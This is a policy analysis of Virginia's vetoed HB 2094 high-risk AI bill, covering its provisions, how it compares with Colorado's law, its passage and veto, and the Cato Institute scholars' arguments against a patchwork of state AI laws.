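# The Cato Institute and HB 2094, Virginia's vetoed high-risk AI bill

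## What Virginia's HB 2094 would have required

HB 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), would have placed duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators passed it in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, had asked for the veto and complained that nobody had properly studied the bill's effects on smaller firms. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America had urged senators to vote the bill down unless they closed its loopholes.

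The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, shares the Chamber's distrust of state AI laws like this one. It is a research charity, whereas a trade association speaks for its member companies and a lobby group tries to win votes for or against particular bills. According to the Cato Institute's *Funding Sources*, it does no lobbying, accepts no government funding, and received 79 percent of its money in fiscal year 2023 from individuals and 2 percent from corporations. Its scholars hold their own views and Cato takes no positions as an organisation, so "Cato opposed HB 2094" can only be shorthand for what particular people there wrote. The R Street Institute, by contrast, is a think tank that asked for a veto in its own name, in its *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025).

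### Which systems and decisions the bill covered

Almost everything in the bill depended on the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system". In the enrolled text, the final version that both chambers passed, this meant a system "specifically intended" either to reach a consequential decision on its own or to be a "substantial factor" in one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Virginia resident got one of nine things:

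- parole, probation, a pardon or other release from custody or court supervision
- a place in education
- access to employment
- a financial or lending service
- access to health care
- housing
- insurance
- marital status
- a legal service

Legislators wanted to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as unlawful unequal treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* pointed out that such discrimination was already illegal. The bill would have added a duty to look for it in advance and keep records of the search.

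The Virginia General Assembly defined "substantial factor" narrowly. An AI output qualified only if it could alter the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. Principal basis meant that someone used the output without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or without "meaningful consideration by a human".

The bill's wording on human involvement is awkward, but it makes more sense to treat a manager who clicks "approve" without looking as having done no review. On a strict reading, any human involvement could take a system out of the bill. That would make the phrase about meaningful consideration redundant, because a decision with no human involvement has had no meaningful human consideration either. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to rule on the question.

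HB 2094 would have protected "consumers", but it excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", which left unclear whether it covered job applicants ranked by a tool an employer had bought. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) described the exclusion as a carve-out for employers using AI. The employment lawyers at Ogletree Deakins argued that a job applicant is acting for personal reasons and so is still a consumer, while an employee whose boss tracks their productivity probably is not. Ogletree Deakins's reading is more convincing, because the bill's reference to "access to employment" would otherwise apply to no one.

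If a recruiter reads the applications, looks at the ranking and makes the final choice, the ranking is not the principal basis for the decision. The tool is therefore not high-risk, and neither the vendor nor the employer has any duties under the bill. The vendor could also rely on the bill's exclusion for systems intended for "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision", which fairly describes sorting applications.

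The bill would have covered a tool that rejected people by itself, provided that somebody intended it for that use. It is less clear whose intention would have counted. Alston & Bird, another law firm, thought the bill might not cover a system whose developer never meant it for high-risk decisions, even if a customer used it for them. If so, a vendor could have sold a tool as advisory only, and an employer that set the tool to send automatic rejections might have argued that it was not a high-risk system.

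The hard case lies in between and is probably the common one. A recruiter receives 400 applications, opens the 20 that the tool ranks highest and hires one of those applicants. A human made the final choice, but nobody considered the other 380 applicants, so the ranking alone decided their outcome. They have a good argument that the bill covers them on the better reading of "principal basis", though the employer would answer that a recruiter oversaw the process throughout.

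The bill also excluded 19 technologies, including spreadsheets, spell-checkers, autonomous vehicles and chatbots whose terms of use forbid discriminatory content. It did not apply to insurers supervised by the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's business regulator, if they were already subject to rules on unfair discrimination. It exempted telehealth companies. It also exempted hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law when the AI's recommendations took effect only if a clinician acted on them, or when the system did administrative work. Most AI systems bought for the federal government were exempt, but those used for employment or housing decisions were not.

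Banks and mortgage lenders counted as compliant if a regulator oversaw them under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI. A similar provision in Colorado's law also requires those rules to be at least as strict as the state's own, but the sentence in Virginia's enrolled text breaks off after the words "and such guidance or regulations". So many of the biggest companies in lending, insurance and health care would have had few or no obligations under the bill, even though all three fields are among its nine kinds of decision.

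The bill placed duties on "persons", and its definition of a person excluded governments. A state parole board would therefore not have been a "deployer", the bill's word for a company that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people.

### What the vendor and the employer would have owed

Return to the tool that rejects applicants by itself. The vendor is the developer, meaning a company that builds or substantially modifies a high-risk system and supplies it to others. It would have owed applicants reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination arising from the uses it intended and agreed by contract. Before supplying the tool, it would also have had to give the employer:

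- a statement of the tool's purpose, intended uses and known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination
- an account of how it tested the tool and what it did to reduce those risks
- a description of the tool's outputs, with instructions on how to use it, how not to use it and how to monitor it
- whatever else the employer needed to complete an impact assessment

If the vendor later changed the tool in a way that created a new material risk of discrimination, it would have had 90 days to update these documents. The vendor could have withheld trade secrets.

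The employer, as deployer, owed reasonable care too, and more besides:

- **A risk management programme.** A written policy had to name the principles, processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination. The yardstick was a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.
- **An impact assessment.** The employer had to complete this written review before first using the tool and again before using any significant update. It covered the tool's purpose, data, outputs, discrimination risks, safeguards and monitoring, and it included an analysis of whether the tool was valid and reliable. The employer had to keep the records for as long as the tool was in use and three years afterwards.
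- **Notice.** By the time the tool interacted with applicants, they had to know that it was an AI system, which of their characteristics it measured, how it did so, why those characteristics mattered for the job and what part humans played.
- **A public summary** of how the employer managed the risk of discrimination.

A rejected applicant would also have had a right to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where practicable, but only if the decision rested on personal data that the applicant had not supplied directly. An applicant rejected on the basis of their own CV and answers would have received the decision "without undue delay" but no explanation. If the tool had also used a purchased background report, the employer would have had to provide all three. For ordinary hiring software, this condition removes much of what the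 appeal right seems to offer.

A company that followed these rules would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could have tried to rebut that presumption in court. EPIC wanted the presumption removed because it saw it as a way for companies to avoid liability for discrimination.

### Enforcement

Only Virginia's attorney general could have enforced the law. A rejected applicant could not have sued under it, but could still have brought any claim available under existing discrimination law. The penalty would have been up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and between $1,000 and $10,000 for a wilful one, plus the state's legal costs. Each violation would have counted separately, and Ogletree Deakins warned that the sums could grow quickly where a system affected many people. If an employer failed to notify 500 applicants and a court treated each failure as a separate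 violation, the penalties could have reached $500,000 without any finding of wilfulness.

The bill would have given companies two ways to correct violations, each with a 45-day limit. A company that found its own violation, through testing or otherwise, would have had a defence if within 45 days it fixed the problem, told the attorney general and showed that it had mitigated any harm, provided it was otherwise in compliance. Separately, before suing, the attorney general would have had to consider with the company whether a cure was possible, and could then have chosen to allow 45 days for it. All of these provisions would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

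### How it compared with Colorado's law

HB 2094 was modeled on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Colorado enacted on May 17, 2024 (Lords, *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The two texts share their structure and much of their wording, but Virginia's was narrower on nearly every point that determines who has which duties. The table gives Colorado's law as signed.

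| | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machine-learning systems | Any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs |
| AI's part in the decision | Principal basis | Enough that it assists and could alter the outcome |
| Test of purpose | "Specifically intended" for such decisions | What the system does when deployed |
| Effect on the person | Getting or not getting the service | Also its cost or terms |
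| Government services | Not listed | Essential services listed |
| People protected | Residents acting in a personal capacity | All residents |
| Developer's public statement | None | Types of system and how it manages their risks |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | None | Within 90 days, from developers and deployers |
| Impact assessment | Before first use and before a significant update | At least yearly, and after substantial changes |
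| Yearly check for discrimination | None | Required |
| Reasons and appeal | Only where the decision used data the person did not supply | For any adverse decision |
| Attorney general's access to records | When relevant to an investigation | On request |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful | $20,000 |
| Start date | July 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

The row on the AI's part in the decision makes the most difference. In Colorado, the ranking tool would have been high-risk and carried a full set of duties even if a careful recruiter made every final choice, because the ranking assists the choice and could change it. In Virginia, the same tool used in the same way would have carried no duties. The row on cost and terms matters too. A lender whose software approves a loan but sets a higher interest rate has made a consequential decision in Colorado, but not under Virginia's text,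 because the lender hasn't denied anyone anything.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted that Virginia's bill was stricter than Colorado's law in a few places. It would have required the analysis of validity and reliability, which Colorado did not. Deployers would have had to tell people the outcome of every consequential decision, good or bad. Developers of high-risk systems that generate images, audio or video would have had to make the output detectable as synthetic, with exceptions.

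HB 2094 also had no exemption for small businesses. Colorado excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk management programme, the impact assessment and the public statement, provided they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. A 20-person firm in Virginia with an automatic screening tool would have had to meet all three requirements. This is the one respect in which the "business-friendly" bill was plainly harder on small companies than Colorado's law. The Office of the Governor of Virginia (2025) cited the burden on "smaller firms and startups" as a reason for the veto.

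Having two such laws raises the problem that critics call a patchwork, in which a national company has to follow many state AI laws with differing definitions and duties. HB 2094 partly addressed this. Virginia would have accepted an impact assessment that a deployer had completed to comply with "another applicable law or regulation" if the assessment was reasonably similar in scope and effect. In the Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025), Jai Jaisimha, who had testified for the bill, praised this as a way to avoid redundant paperwork.

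The clause does not mention other states, but its wording is broad enough to include them. The Colorado General Assembly had enacted almost the same sentence a year earlier, so an employer hiring in both states could probably have written one assessment for both, perhaps adding a section on validity and reliability for Virginia. The employer would still have had to determine under two different definitions whether its ranking tool was high-risk, send applicants in each state different notices, and offer them different rights of appeal.

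## The fight over the bill and Governor Youngkin's veto, January to March 2025

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat from Manassas, filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025. The bill resembled Colorado's law by design. According to Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025), Maldonado had spent a few years working with legislators from Colorado, Connecticut and other states. Their bills grew out of a multistate working group that hoped to "minimize patchwork legislation around the nation" while Congress did nothing. Critics attacked HB 2094 for adding to the patchwork, although it began partly as an attempt to prevent one.

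### Passage through the General Assembly

The bill won every vote, but never by more than six votes, according to *HB2094* (2025), a page from the Virginia Public Access Project, which tracks state politics.

| Date | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House Communications subcommittee | 6 | 4 |
| January 27 | House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee | 12 | 10 |
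| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12 | 10 |
| February 4 | Full House | 51 | 47 |
| February 12 | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9 | 3 |
| February 14 | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9 | 4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate | 21 | 19 |
| February 20 | Full House, accepting the Senate's text | 52 | 46 |

Pluribus News's *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) described the bill as passing along party lines, while the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) claimed it had bipartisan support. Pluribus News is closer to the truth. Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats, so at least one Republican must have voted yes on February 20, but the vote totals otherwise closely match the number of seats each party held.

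Maldonado told the Senate committee on February 12 that dozens of interested parties had worked on the bill for over a year. According to Andrews's account of the hearing in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, each of them had got some of what they wanted into the bill, but not all of it. Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the same committee they supported the amended version. Youngkin could now sign the bill, veto it or send it back with amendments, and Maldonado had said she was open to further changes.

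### The case for the bill

Maldonado's main argument, as she told Virginia Mercury, was that legislators should act early on AI rather than leave it to the market, as they had done with social media. Youngkin had signed an executive order on AI in 2024, but a later governor could drop it, and she wanted rules that "don't expire depending on who's in office". Senator Lashrecse Aird, another Democrat, planned a separate bill for public bodies, which HB 2094 did not cover.

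Consumer Reports (2025), which opposed the bill's wording, gave senators some of the best evidence of harm. It described a résumé-screening program that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as two top predictors of job success. Another assessment tool gave high marks for English to someone who had answered only in German. In the group's national survey of 2,022 adults, a majority were uncomfortable with each use it asked about, such as banks using algorithms to decide on loans and landlords using AI to screen tenants.

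These examples matter because opponents usually replied that discrimination is already illegal. That is true, but applicants can use the law only if they have some reason to suspect discrimination, and an automatic rejection gives them very little. The employer may not know what the tool is doing either. Consumer Reports argued that people need to know how companies make decisions to use their existing rights. On this view, the bill's notices and assessments would have made existing law usable.

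Adam Cappio, an analyst at the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote that the bill made clear what companies had to do to comply by naming recognised risk-management standards. Cappio conceded that the bill might shift too many duties from developers to deployers but thought the deployers' duties were reasonable in practice. Jai Jaisimha, the coalition's co-founder, added that people will not trust AI, or get its full benefits, unless the companies behind it are open and accountable.

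Renee Ding, who manages a fund for Democratic candidates, stressed in Cardinal News (2025) that the bill was narrow, covering only systems that decide "with no human input". This slightly understates the bill's scope, since decisions that a person approves without real review should count too, but it is closer to the enrolled text than much of what the bill's opponents wrote.

### Was it a European law?

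The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments* on the bill show support only from the Transparency Coalition. The objectors included the payments industry's trade association, which feared that the bill would cover harmless software that sorts expenses for tax. That seems wrong, because sorting expenses does not decide whether anyone gets a loan. Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, objected that the bill's definition of discrimination excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. Nobody from Cato filed a comment.

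Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the most sweeping objection, in testimony for the January 27 hearing. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) called the bill "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy", which in his view treats innovators as guilty until they prove their innocence. He said companies would have to wait while officials interpreted terms such as "consequential decisions" in a "highly politicized permitting process". He blamed such rules for Europe's weakness in technology: two of the world's 25 largest digital companies are European and 19 are American. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, told Youngkin that the bill followed the European model.

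The bill required no permits, so a vendor could have put a hiring tool on sale, and the attorney general could have acted only afterwards. The company counts are also weak evidence, because Europe already had few giant technology firms before the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018 and its AI Act became law in 2024.

In *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the bill with the EU's AI Act and found that Virginia's drafters had borrowed from it. They used the same four exclusions as the EU for systems that do only narrow, preparatory or similar tasks, while Colorado's law has two of them. They also appear to have copied the EU's rule on labelling synthetic content. But exclusions narrow what a law covers, so the borrowed parts mostly helped business.

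The EU's rules are far more burdensome than Virginia's bill. The EU regulates the product, so a company must make each high-risk system it sells meet technical requirements on matters such as logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Caroli counted nine such requirements, plus ten duties on the company itself, compared with two duties for a developer in Virginia. European authorities can take a system off the market. Fines for breaking the EU's high-risk rules reach €15 million, while Virginia's bill capped fines at $10,000 per violation.

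Caroli did find two faults in the bill that support the opponents' case. Its definition of an AI system left out autonomy, so it might have covered simple prediction software that the EU's AI rules do not. It also put more duties on deployers than on developers, the reverse of the EU's approach, although deployers are usually smaller and know less about AI. Caroli's example was a public school struggling with a fifty-page technical standard. The bill did not bind government bodies such as public schools, but a small letting agency with an automatic screening tool would have had the same trouble.

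### Existing law and the duty of care

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted legislators to first identify harms that existing law does not cover, and to write new rules only for those. It told Youngkin that the General Assembly had not done this. It also said the bill failed to "harmonize" with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's anti-discrimination law, but did not name a conflicting provision.

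Consumer Reports, on the other side of the debate, did describe a clash between HB 2094 and existing law. If an employer completed all the paperwork but its hiring tool still discriminated, the employer might have complied with HB 2094 while breaking employment law, and a jury would have to make sense of both. Consumer Reports also feared that court rulings under the new law would gradually weaken the older civil rights laws. This is a real problem with the bill, though a sentence giving the older laws priority might have fixed it.

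In its January 27 letter to the subcommittee, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warned of a "growing patchwork of State AI laws" that would burden companies already using AI tools. Both the Chamber and Thierer used this as a supporting argument, and Thierer gave it one sentence in his testimony.

ALEC Action (2025), the lobbying arm of a network of mostly conservative state legislators that writes model bills, attacked the duty of care, which makes a company liable for failing to guard against a foreseeable risk even if it meant no harm. It wanted the law to punish specific harmful conduct instead. It also borrowed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's argument that rules like these punish "Little Tech" because only the big incumbents can easily afford to comply. It recommended Utah's approach, in which a state "learning laboratory" studies AI and can agree to relax some rules for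 a startup while the startup tests a product.

ALEC Action also claimed that the definitions could cover nearly all modern software, but the enrolled bill's test for high-risk systems was too narrow for that. The worry about the duty of care is more serious, but the bill presumed that a compliant company had taken reasonable care, which would have removed much of the risk. Consumer Reports thought the duty was too weak, because civil rights laws forbid discrimination outright and a mere duty to be careful suggests that discrimination by software is a lesser wrong.

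### What compliance would have cost

The best-known estimates of the bill's cost differ almost tenfold. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) reported that unnamed "industry analysts" expected it to cost AI developers nearly $30 million. The Chamber of Progress, a coalition backed by technology companies, published a figure of $290 million. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News that compliance could cost "Virginia's AI stakeholders" that amount, with further costs each time a model was updated. CIO Dive reported the same figure and dated the analysis to February. The smaller figure may be the developers' share of the larger one, or one of the two may contain a decimal error.

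Kovacevich did not say how the coalition reached its total, how many companies it covered, what each would pay, or whether the cost was one-time or annual. In the same article he valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, so the estimate equals about 17 percent of the sector, which is hard to believe for so narrow a bill. If "stakeholders" includes ordinary businesses that use AI, the comparison with the sector is unfair, but then the estimate depends almost entirely on how many such businesses there are.

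In the free-market Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025), Caleb Taylor put the annual cost at $10,000 to $500,000 for a small business and possibly over $10 million for a large corporation, again without giving a source or method. The Chamber of Progress's $290 million would cover 29,000 small firms at Taylor's lowest figure and 580 at his highest, so the two estimates do little to confirm each other. Taylor also wrote on January 29, before the Senate replaced the bill's text.

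A serious estimate of the bill's cost to businesses would start with the number of Virginia firms that let software make decisions without meaningful human review. It would exclude the exempt banks, insurers and hospitals, and subtract what the remaining firms already spend on checking for discrimination. It would also account for the cheapest way to avoid the bill's requirements, which was to have a person read the applications. Neither Kovacevich nor Taylor showed any of this or estimated the harm from discrimination that the bill might have prevented.

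Ding went too far when she wrote that the industry's figures "border on fraud", and she had no figures of her own, but the industry had given readers no way to check its numbers. The only cost with a clear origin is a small one, from a state analysis that Thierer cited. It put enforcement at $425,475 a year, for two more lawyers and an investigator.

### The complaint that it was too weak

Privacy and consumer groups worried that the bill would barely affect companies. In their February 16 letter, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America objected to the narrow definitions, the exclusion of people acting in an employment context, the exemptions for entire organisations and the lack of any right to sue. They also wanted to stop companies from refusing appeals because an appeal was not in the consumer's "best interest", and from withholding trade secrets and other confidential information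 even from the attorney general.

The narrow definitions were the most damaging loophole, because each company would have judged for itself whether its software was the principal basis for a decision. Consumer Reports pointed out that if a company wrongly decided its software was not, it would also have made no disclosures, so the attorney general would have struggled to discover the mistake. New York City had already used similar wording in Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. Cornell researchers found extremely low compliance with that law and partly blamed its definition of "substantial factor".

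It is hard to accept both this criticism and the industry's cost figures in full. If most companies could have used the bill's definitions to exempt themselves, it would not have cost $290 million. Most likely, cautious firms would have paid for assessments, while careless ones, which most needed checking, would have declared themselves exempt. After the veto, EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said the group was "pleased to see it vetoed".

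### The veto message

Five days before the deadline, a spokesperson for Youngkin said only that the governor was still working through many of the 900 bills on his desk (Washington Examiner, *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*, 2025). Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, the day of the deadline. That day he also signed HB 2124, another of Maldonado's bills, which extends the law on libel and slander to AI-made content. So he was willing to apply existing law to AI, and the reasons he gave for the veto fit a preference for that approach (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025).

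Youngkin first pointed to his 2024 executive order and the expert task force it created. The order governs state agencies and, through them, the companies that sell them AI. It does not protect applicants rejected by a private landlord's software.

Youngkin then wrote that many laws already protect consumers in areas including discrimination, privacy and libel. This is true, and the bill's supporters never denied it, but he did not answer their point that people often cannot tell when software has broken those laws.

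Youngkin also objected that the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry. Thierer had made nearly the opposite complaint, that its terms were too open-ended. A company could fairly object to both, since vague terms might trigger fixed paperwork, but the bill was less rigid than Youngkin suggested. It required "reasonable" care, and companies could follow the latest version of an industry standard.

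Youngkin's strongest reason for the veto was the burden on small firms without compliance departments, because HB 2094 lacked even the partial exemption that Colorado gives them. This was also the easiest fault to fix. He could have returned the bill with an exemption for small deployers, and Maldonado had said she would consider changes. That he vetoed it instead suggests he objected to the whole approach.

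Finally, Youngkin predicted harm to jobs and investment. He cited the 10,000 startups that his administration had set out to help launch, but he did not estimate the bill's effect on them and used none of the industry's cost figures. His warning about "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" closely resembles a line from Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech that the R Street Institute (2025) had quoted to him in its veto letter. CSIS's Caroli attributed the veto to the Trump administration's campaign against regulation and to "the state's Republican majority". The first explanation is plausible, but the second is wrong because Democrats controlled both chambers.

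Youngkin did not mention differing state laws, Colorado or Congress in his veto message, although the Chamber's veto letter had raised concerns about a patchwork of state laws. Thierer raised the subject again after the veto, telling CIO Dive that the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures threatened "a confusing patchwork of regulatory policies". Cato reportedly welcomed the veto for the same reason.

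Maldonado said she was disappointed. She had seemed to expect the veto, and the week before had told a radio interviewer that she was ready to reintroduce the bill the following year. The House sustained the veto on April 2, probably without a roll call on overriding it. VPAP lists no vote count for that step, whereas LegiPlex (2025) shows that an attempt to override the veto of another bill, HB 2764, failed in a recorded vote that day, 50 to 46, with 64 votes needed. An override of HB 2094 would almost certainly have failed too. The bill had won 52 votes on February 20, when 98 delegates voted, and a two-thirds majority with the same turnout would have taken 66.

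## Cato's case against the bill and against separate state AI laws, 2025

No known article, testimony or official comment by a Cato scholar mentions HB 2094, though a blog post from spring 2025 could have been missed. The claim that Cato welcomed the veto may come from confusing Cato with the International Center for Law & Economics, another free-market research group, whose survey of state AI laws has a passage headed "Virginia: A Welcome Veto". Cato's scholars published a good deal in 2025 about state AI laws in general. Most of it would count against Virginia's bill, but they did not apply it to Virginia.

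### What Cato's scholars published

In March 2025, shortly before the veto, Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy research fellow at Cato, responded to a White House request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information* deals with tariffs and political bias in AI models. It mentions the states only in passing, saying that a firm federal stand against government-imposed bias could influence them.

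Mittelsteadt argued that developers cannot remove bias completely and that exhaustive testing costs too much. His argument gives little reason to oppose a bill about discrimination, because he had in mind systems that can write almost anything. An employer can test a tool that accepts or rejects applicants by comparing its results for men and women.

On June 10, while Congress was debating a ban on state AI laws, the Cato Institute published *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* by Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. Levine mainly argues that the cost of a rule includes the products that nobody builds because of it. He discusses Colorado and Utah but not Virginia.

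Two days later Jennifer Huddleston, Cato's senior fellow in technology policy, published the blog post "Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation". Mittelsteadt followed on June 24 with "The Safety Risks of the Coming AI Regulatory Patchwork", which Cato Podcast's *From Risk to Innovation* (2025) lists among its readings.

Huddleston gave the fullest statement of Cato's case in September. She was responding to a request from the Justice Department and the White House's National Economic Council for examples of state laws that harm the national economy or interstate commerce. *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* names Colorado, New York, California and Texas. Virginia's bill had died five months earlier.

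Mittelsteadt and Huddleston signed their comments as individuals, and the Cato Institute's edition of Levine's paper carries a notice that his views should not be attributed to Cato. But the three agree closely enough that their writings make up one argument.

### The patchwork argument and its evidence

Huddleston thinks that any AI regulation should usually be federal because AI products cross state lines. A company may train a model in one state, run it on computers in another and sell it in all fifty. Levine explains the constitutional basis with the example of an Iowa farmer who sells corn to a Louisiana popcorn company, a sale that Congress may regulate as interstate commerce.

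That is right about the sale, but Louisiana's discrimination law still applies when the popcorn company hires someone. HB 2094 mostly concerned decisions like hiring. It would have imposed duties on developers in other states, but its rules for deployers covered decisions about Virginia residents, and Virginia employers and landlords would have made many of those decisions.

Huddleston then argues that each state's separate definitions and duties add to the cost of selling nationwide. She takes her figures from privacy law, where more than 19 states have passed comprehensive statutes. She puts the extra cost for a small business with a website at tens of thousands of dollars. She also cites a projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that the patchwork of state privacy laws will cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032. California's estimate, which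 she also cites, is that initial compliance with its privacy law could cost over $55 billion.

These figures are weaker support than they look. The trillion-dollar projection is a forecast from January 2022, not a measurement of the laws states have passed since. The $55 billion is the cost of one California law, and a federal law with the same content would presumably have cost those companies about as much. That figure therefore reflects the law's strictness rather than differences between states.

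Evidence from Europe has the same limitation. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), which quotes Huddleston on the patchwork, also cites research that found fewer new apps than expected in Europe after the EU's privacy law took effect. But that law is a single rule for the whole EU, which is what is supposed to fix a patchwork.

Mittelsteadt gives a better example of how differences between state laws can themselves cause harm. In testimony to a Massachusetts legislative committee, he pointed out that experts disagree on what counts as AI and how to measure it, so two states' transparency rules are likely to clash. A shopper in Fall River, on the Rhode Island border, might see a service labelled "AI" on one block and "not AI" a few streets away. He added that people will not use driverless cars that cannot legally cross a state line, and will therefore lose a technology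 that could prevent many deaths. This is a strong case for uniform rules on cars, but HB 2094 excluded autonomous vehicles.

Some states run "sandboxes", which relax certain rules for companies testing a product. A late 2025 Cato Institute post on federal preemption argues that a company would have to apply separately in each state unless the states recognised each other's approvals.

Huddleston and Levine both say that small firms suffer most, because a large company can spread the cost of a lawyer over more customers. That reasoning is sound, but Levine's evidence about AI in particular comes from interested parties. His source for the claim that large firms gain from complex rules is a post by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz about a California bill. He also cites a letter in which Colorado startups and small businesses complained about their state's law. The argument about small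 firms is fair against HB 2094, but it supports a small-business exemption like Colorado's at least as well as it supports taking AI regulation away from the states.

Levine, citing a 2024 article by Huddleston, also warns of a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products for the biggest states, so smaller states end up subject to rules they never passed. The Cato post on preemption suggests that a company might even keep a product off the whole American market to avoid breaking one state's law.

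The post uses Colorado as its example and mistakenly describes the state as regulating AI models. Colorado regulates systems that contribute to important decisions, whatever model they run on, and a vendor that disliked its rules could stop selling hiring software there. Levine's European evidence also suggests that companies can avoid one market's rules without leaving other markets. He says that the EU's AI Act is discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe, but he does not suggest that they have stopped launching them in America.

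The Sacramento Effect is also somewhat at odds with the claim that costs multiply, because if every company follows the strictest state, it has only one set of rules to follow. Huddleston's answer, in the passage on privacy that Truth on the Market quotes, is that the laws follow different models, so businesses "may not merely be able to comply with the most restrictive one". Both effects could occur together if the strictest state determines how a company designs its product while every state requires its own paperwork. How far that would have happened with AI depends on how much the laws differed.

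Finally, Cato's scholars say existing law already covers most of the harms. Another Cato post, from autumn 2025, notes that courts have punished lawyers whose briefs cited cases AI had invented. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, has told its members that its ordinary rules apply when they use AI. Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in 2023 that "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

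This shows that existing laws apply to new software, but it does not address the supporters' point about detection. Although a judge can check in a minute whether a cited case exists, a rejected applicant cannot inspect a hiring tool.

### A firm in both Virginia and Colorado

A hypothetical staffing company has 60 employees, offices in Richmond and Denver, and software that rejects some applicants automatically. It would have had duties in both states because it is too big for Colorado's small-business exemption. The law firm Baker McKenzie described Virginia's regime as "largely mirroring" Colorado's, so much of the work would have overlapped. The table shows what Virginia would have required of this company beyond Colorado's law as signed.

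| Task | Extra work for Virginia |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the tool is high-risk | A second legal analysis, under a narrower definition |
| Risk management programme | Little or none |
| Impact assessment | A section on validity and reliability |
| Notice to applicants | A separate version with Virginia's required details |
| Telling people the outcome | Every applicant, including the successful ones |
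| Reasons and appeal | Little or none, since Colorado's right is wider |
| Yearly check and reports to the attorney general | None |

So a company that followed Colorado's rules everywhere would have had fairly little left to do in Virginia. Virginia's bill accepted impact assessments written for other laws, so the company would not have had to write a second one, probably the most laborious document of all. A company that started with Virginia's rules would have saved less work. Colorado required a new assessment at least once a year, so one written for Virginia and left unchanged until the next software update would soon have been out of date under Colorado's law.

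Nobody seems to have estimated how much this overlap would have saved. The Reason Foundation, another libertarian think tank, cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company for the first year under a similar California law on automated decisions. If Virginia's law had cost the same again, with no overlap, the staffing company would have paid $40,000. With a shared assessment and risk programme, complying with the second law should have cost it much less than complying with the first.

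Companies whose duties fell mostly in one state, because of Colorado's small-business exemption or Virginia's narrower definition, would have had few duplicate compliance costs. They would still have needed a lawyer to tell them which duties applied, and for a small company those legal fees may be the larger part of the cost of differing state laws.

Fifty separately drafted state laws would be much worse than two closely related ones, and the clause on assessments would not help where another state required something quite different.

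In 2025 that was still a long way off. By CSIS's count, HB 2094 would have been only the second broad state AI law. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, by Engine, a group that represents startups, found similar bills advancing in Connecticut and Texas. Connecticut's bill got no further than the state Senate. The Texas sponsor rewrote his bill to focus on government agencies, according to the think tank Brookings. That left Colorado with the only broad law, which it had postponed.

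The Cato post on preemption counts more than 1,000 state AI bills and more than 160 laws. Many of those laws place no requirements on a company that uses hiring software, so the totals overstate the patchwork of rules it faces. By May 2024, according to Levine, 28 states had passed laws to study AI, 18 had made it a crime to create pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent, and 14 had rules on deepfakes in elections.

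### The ten-year moratorium

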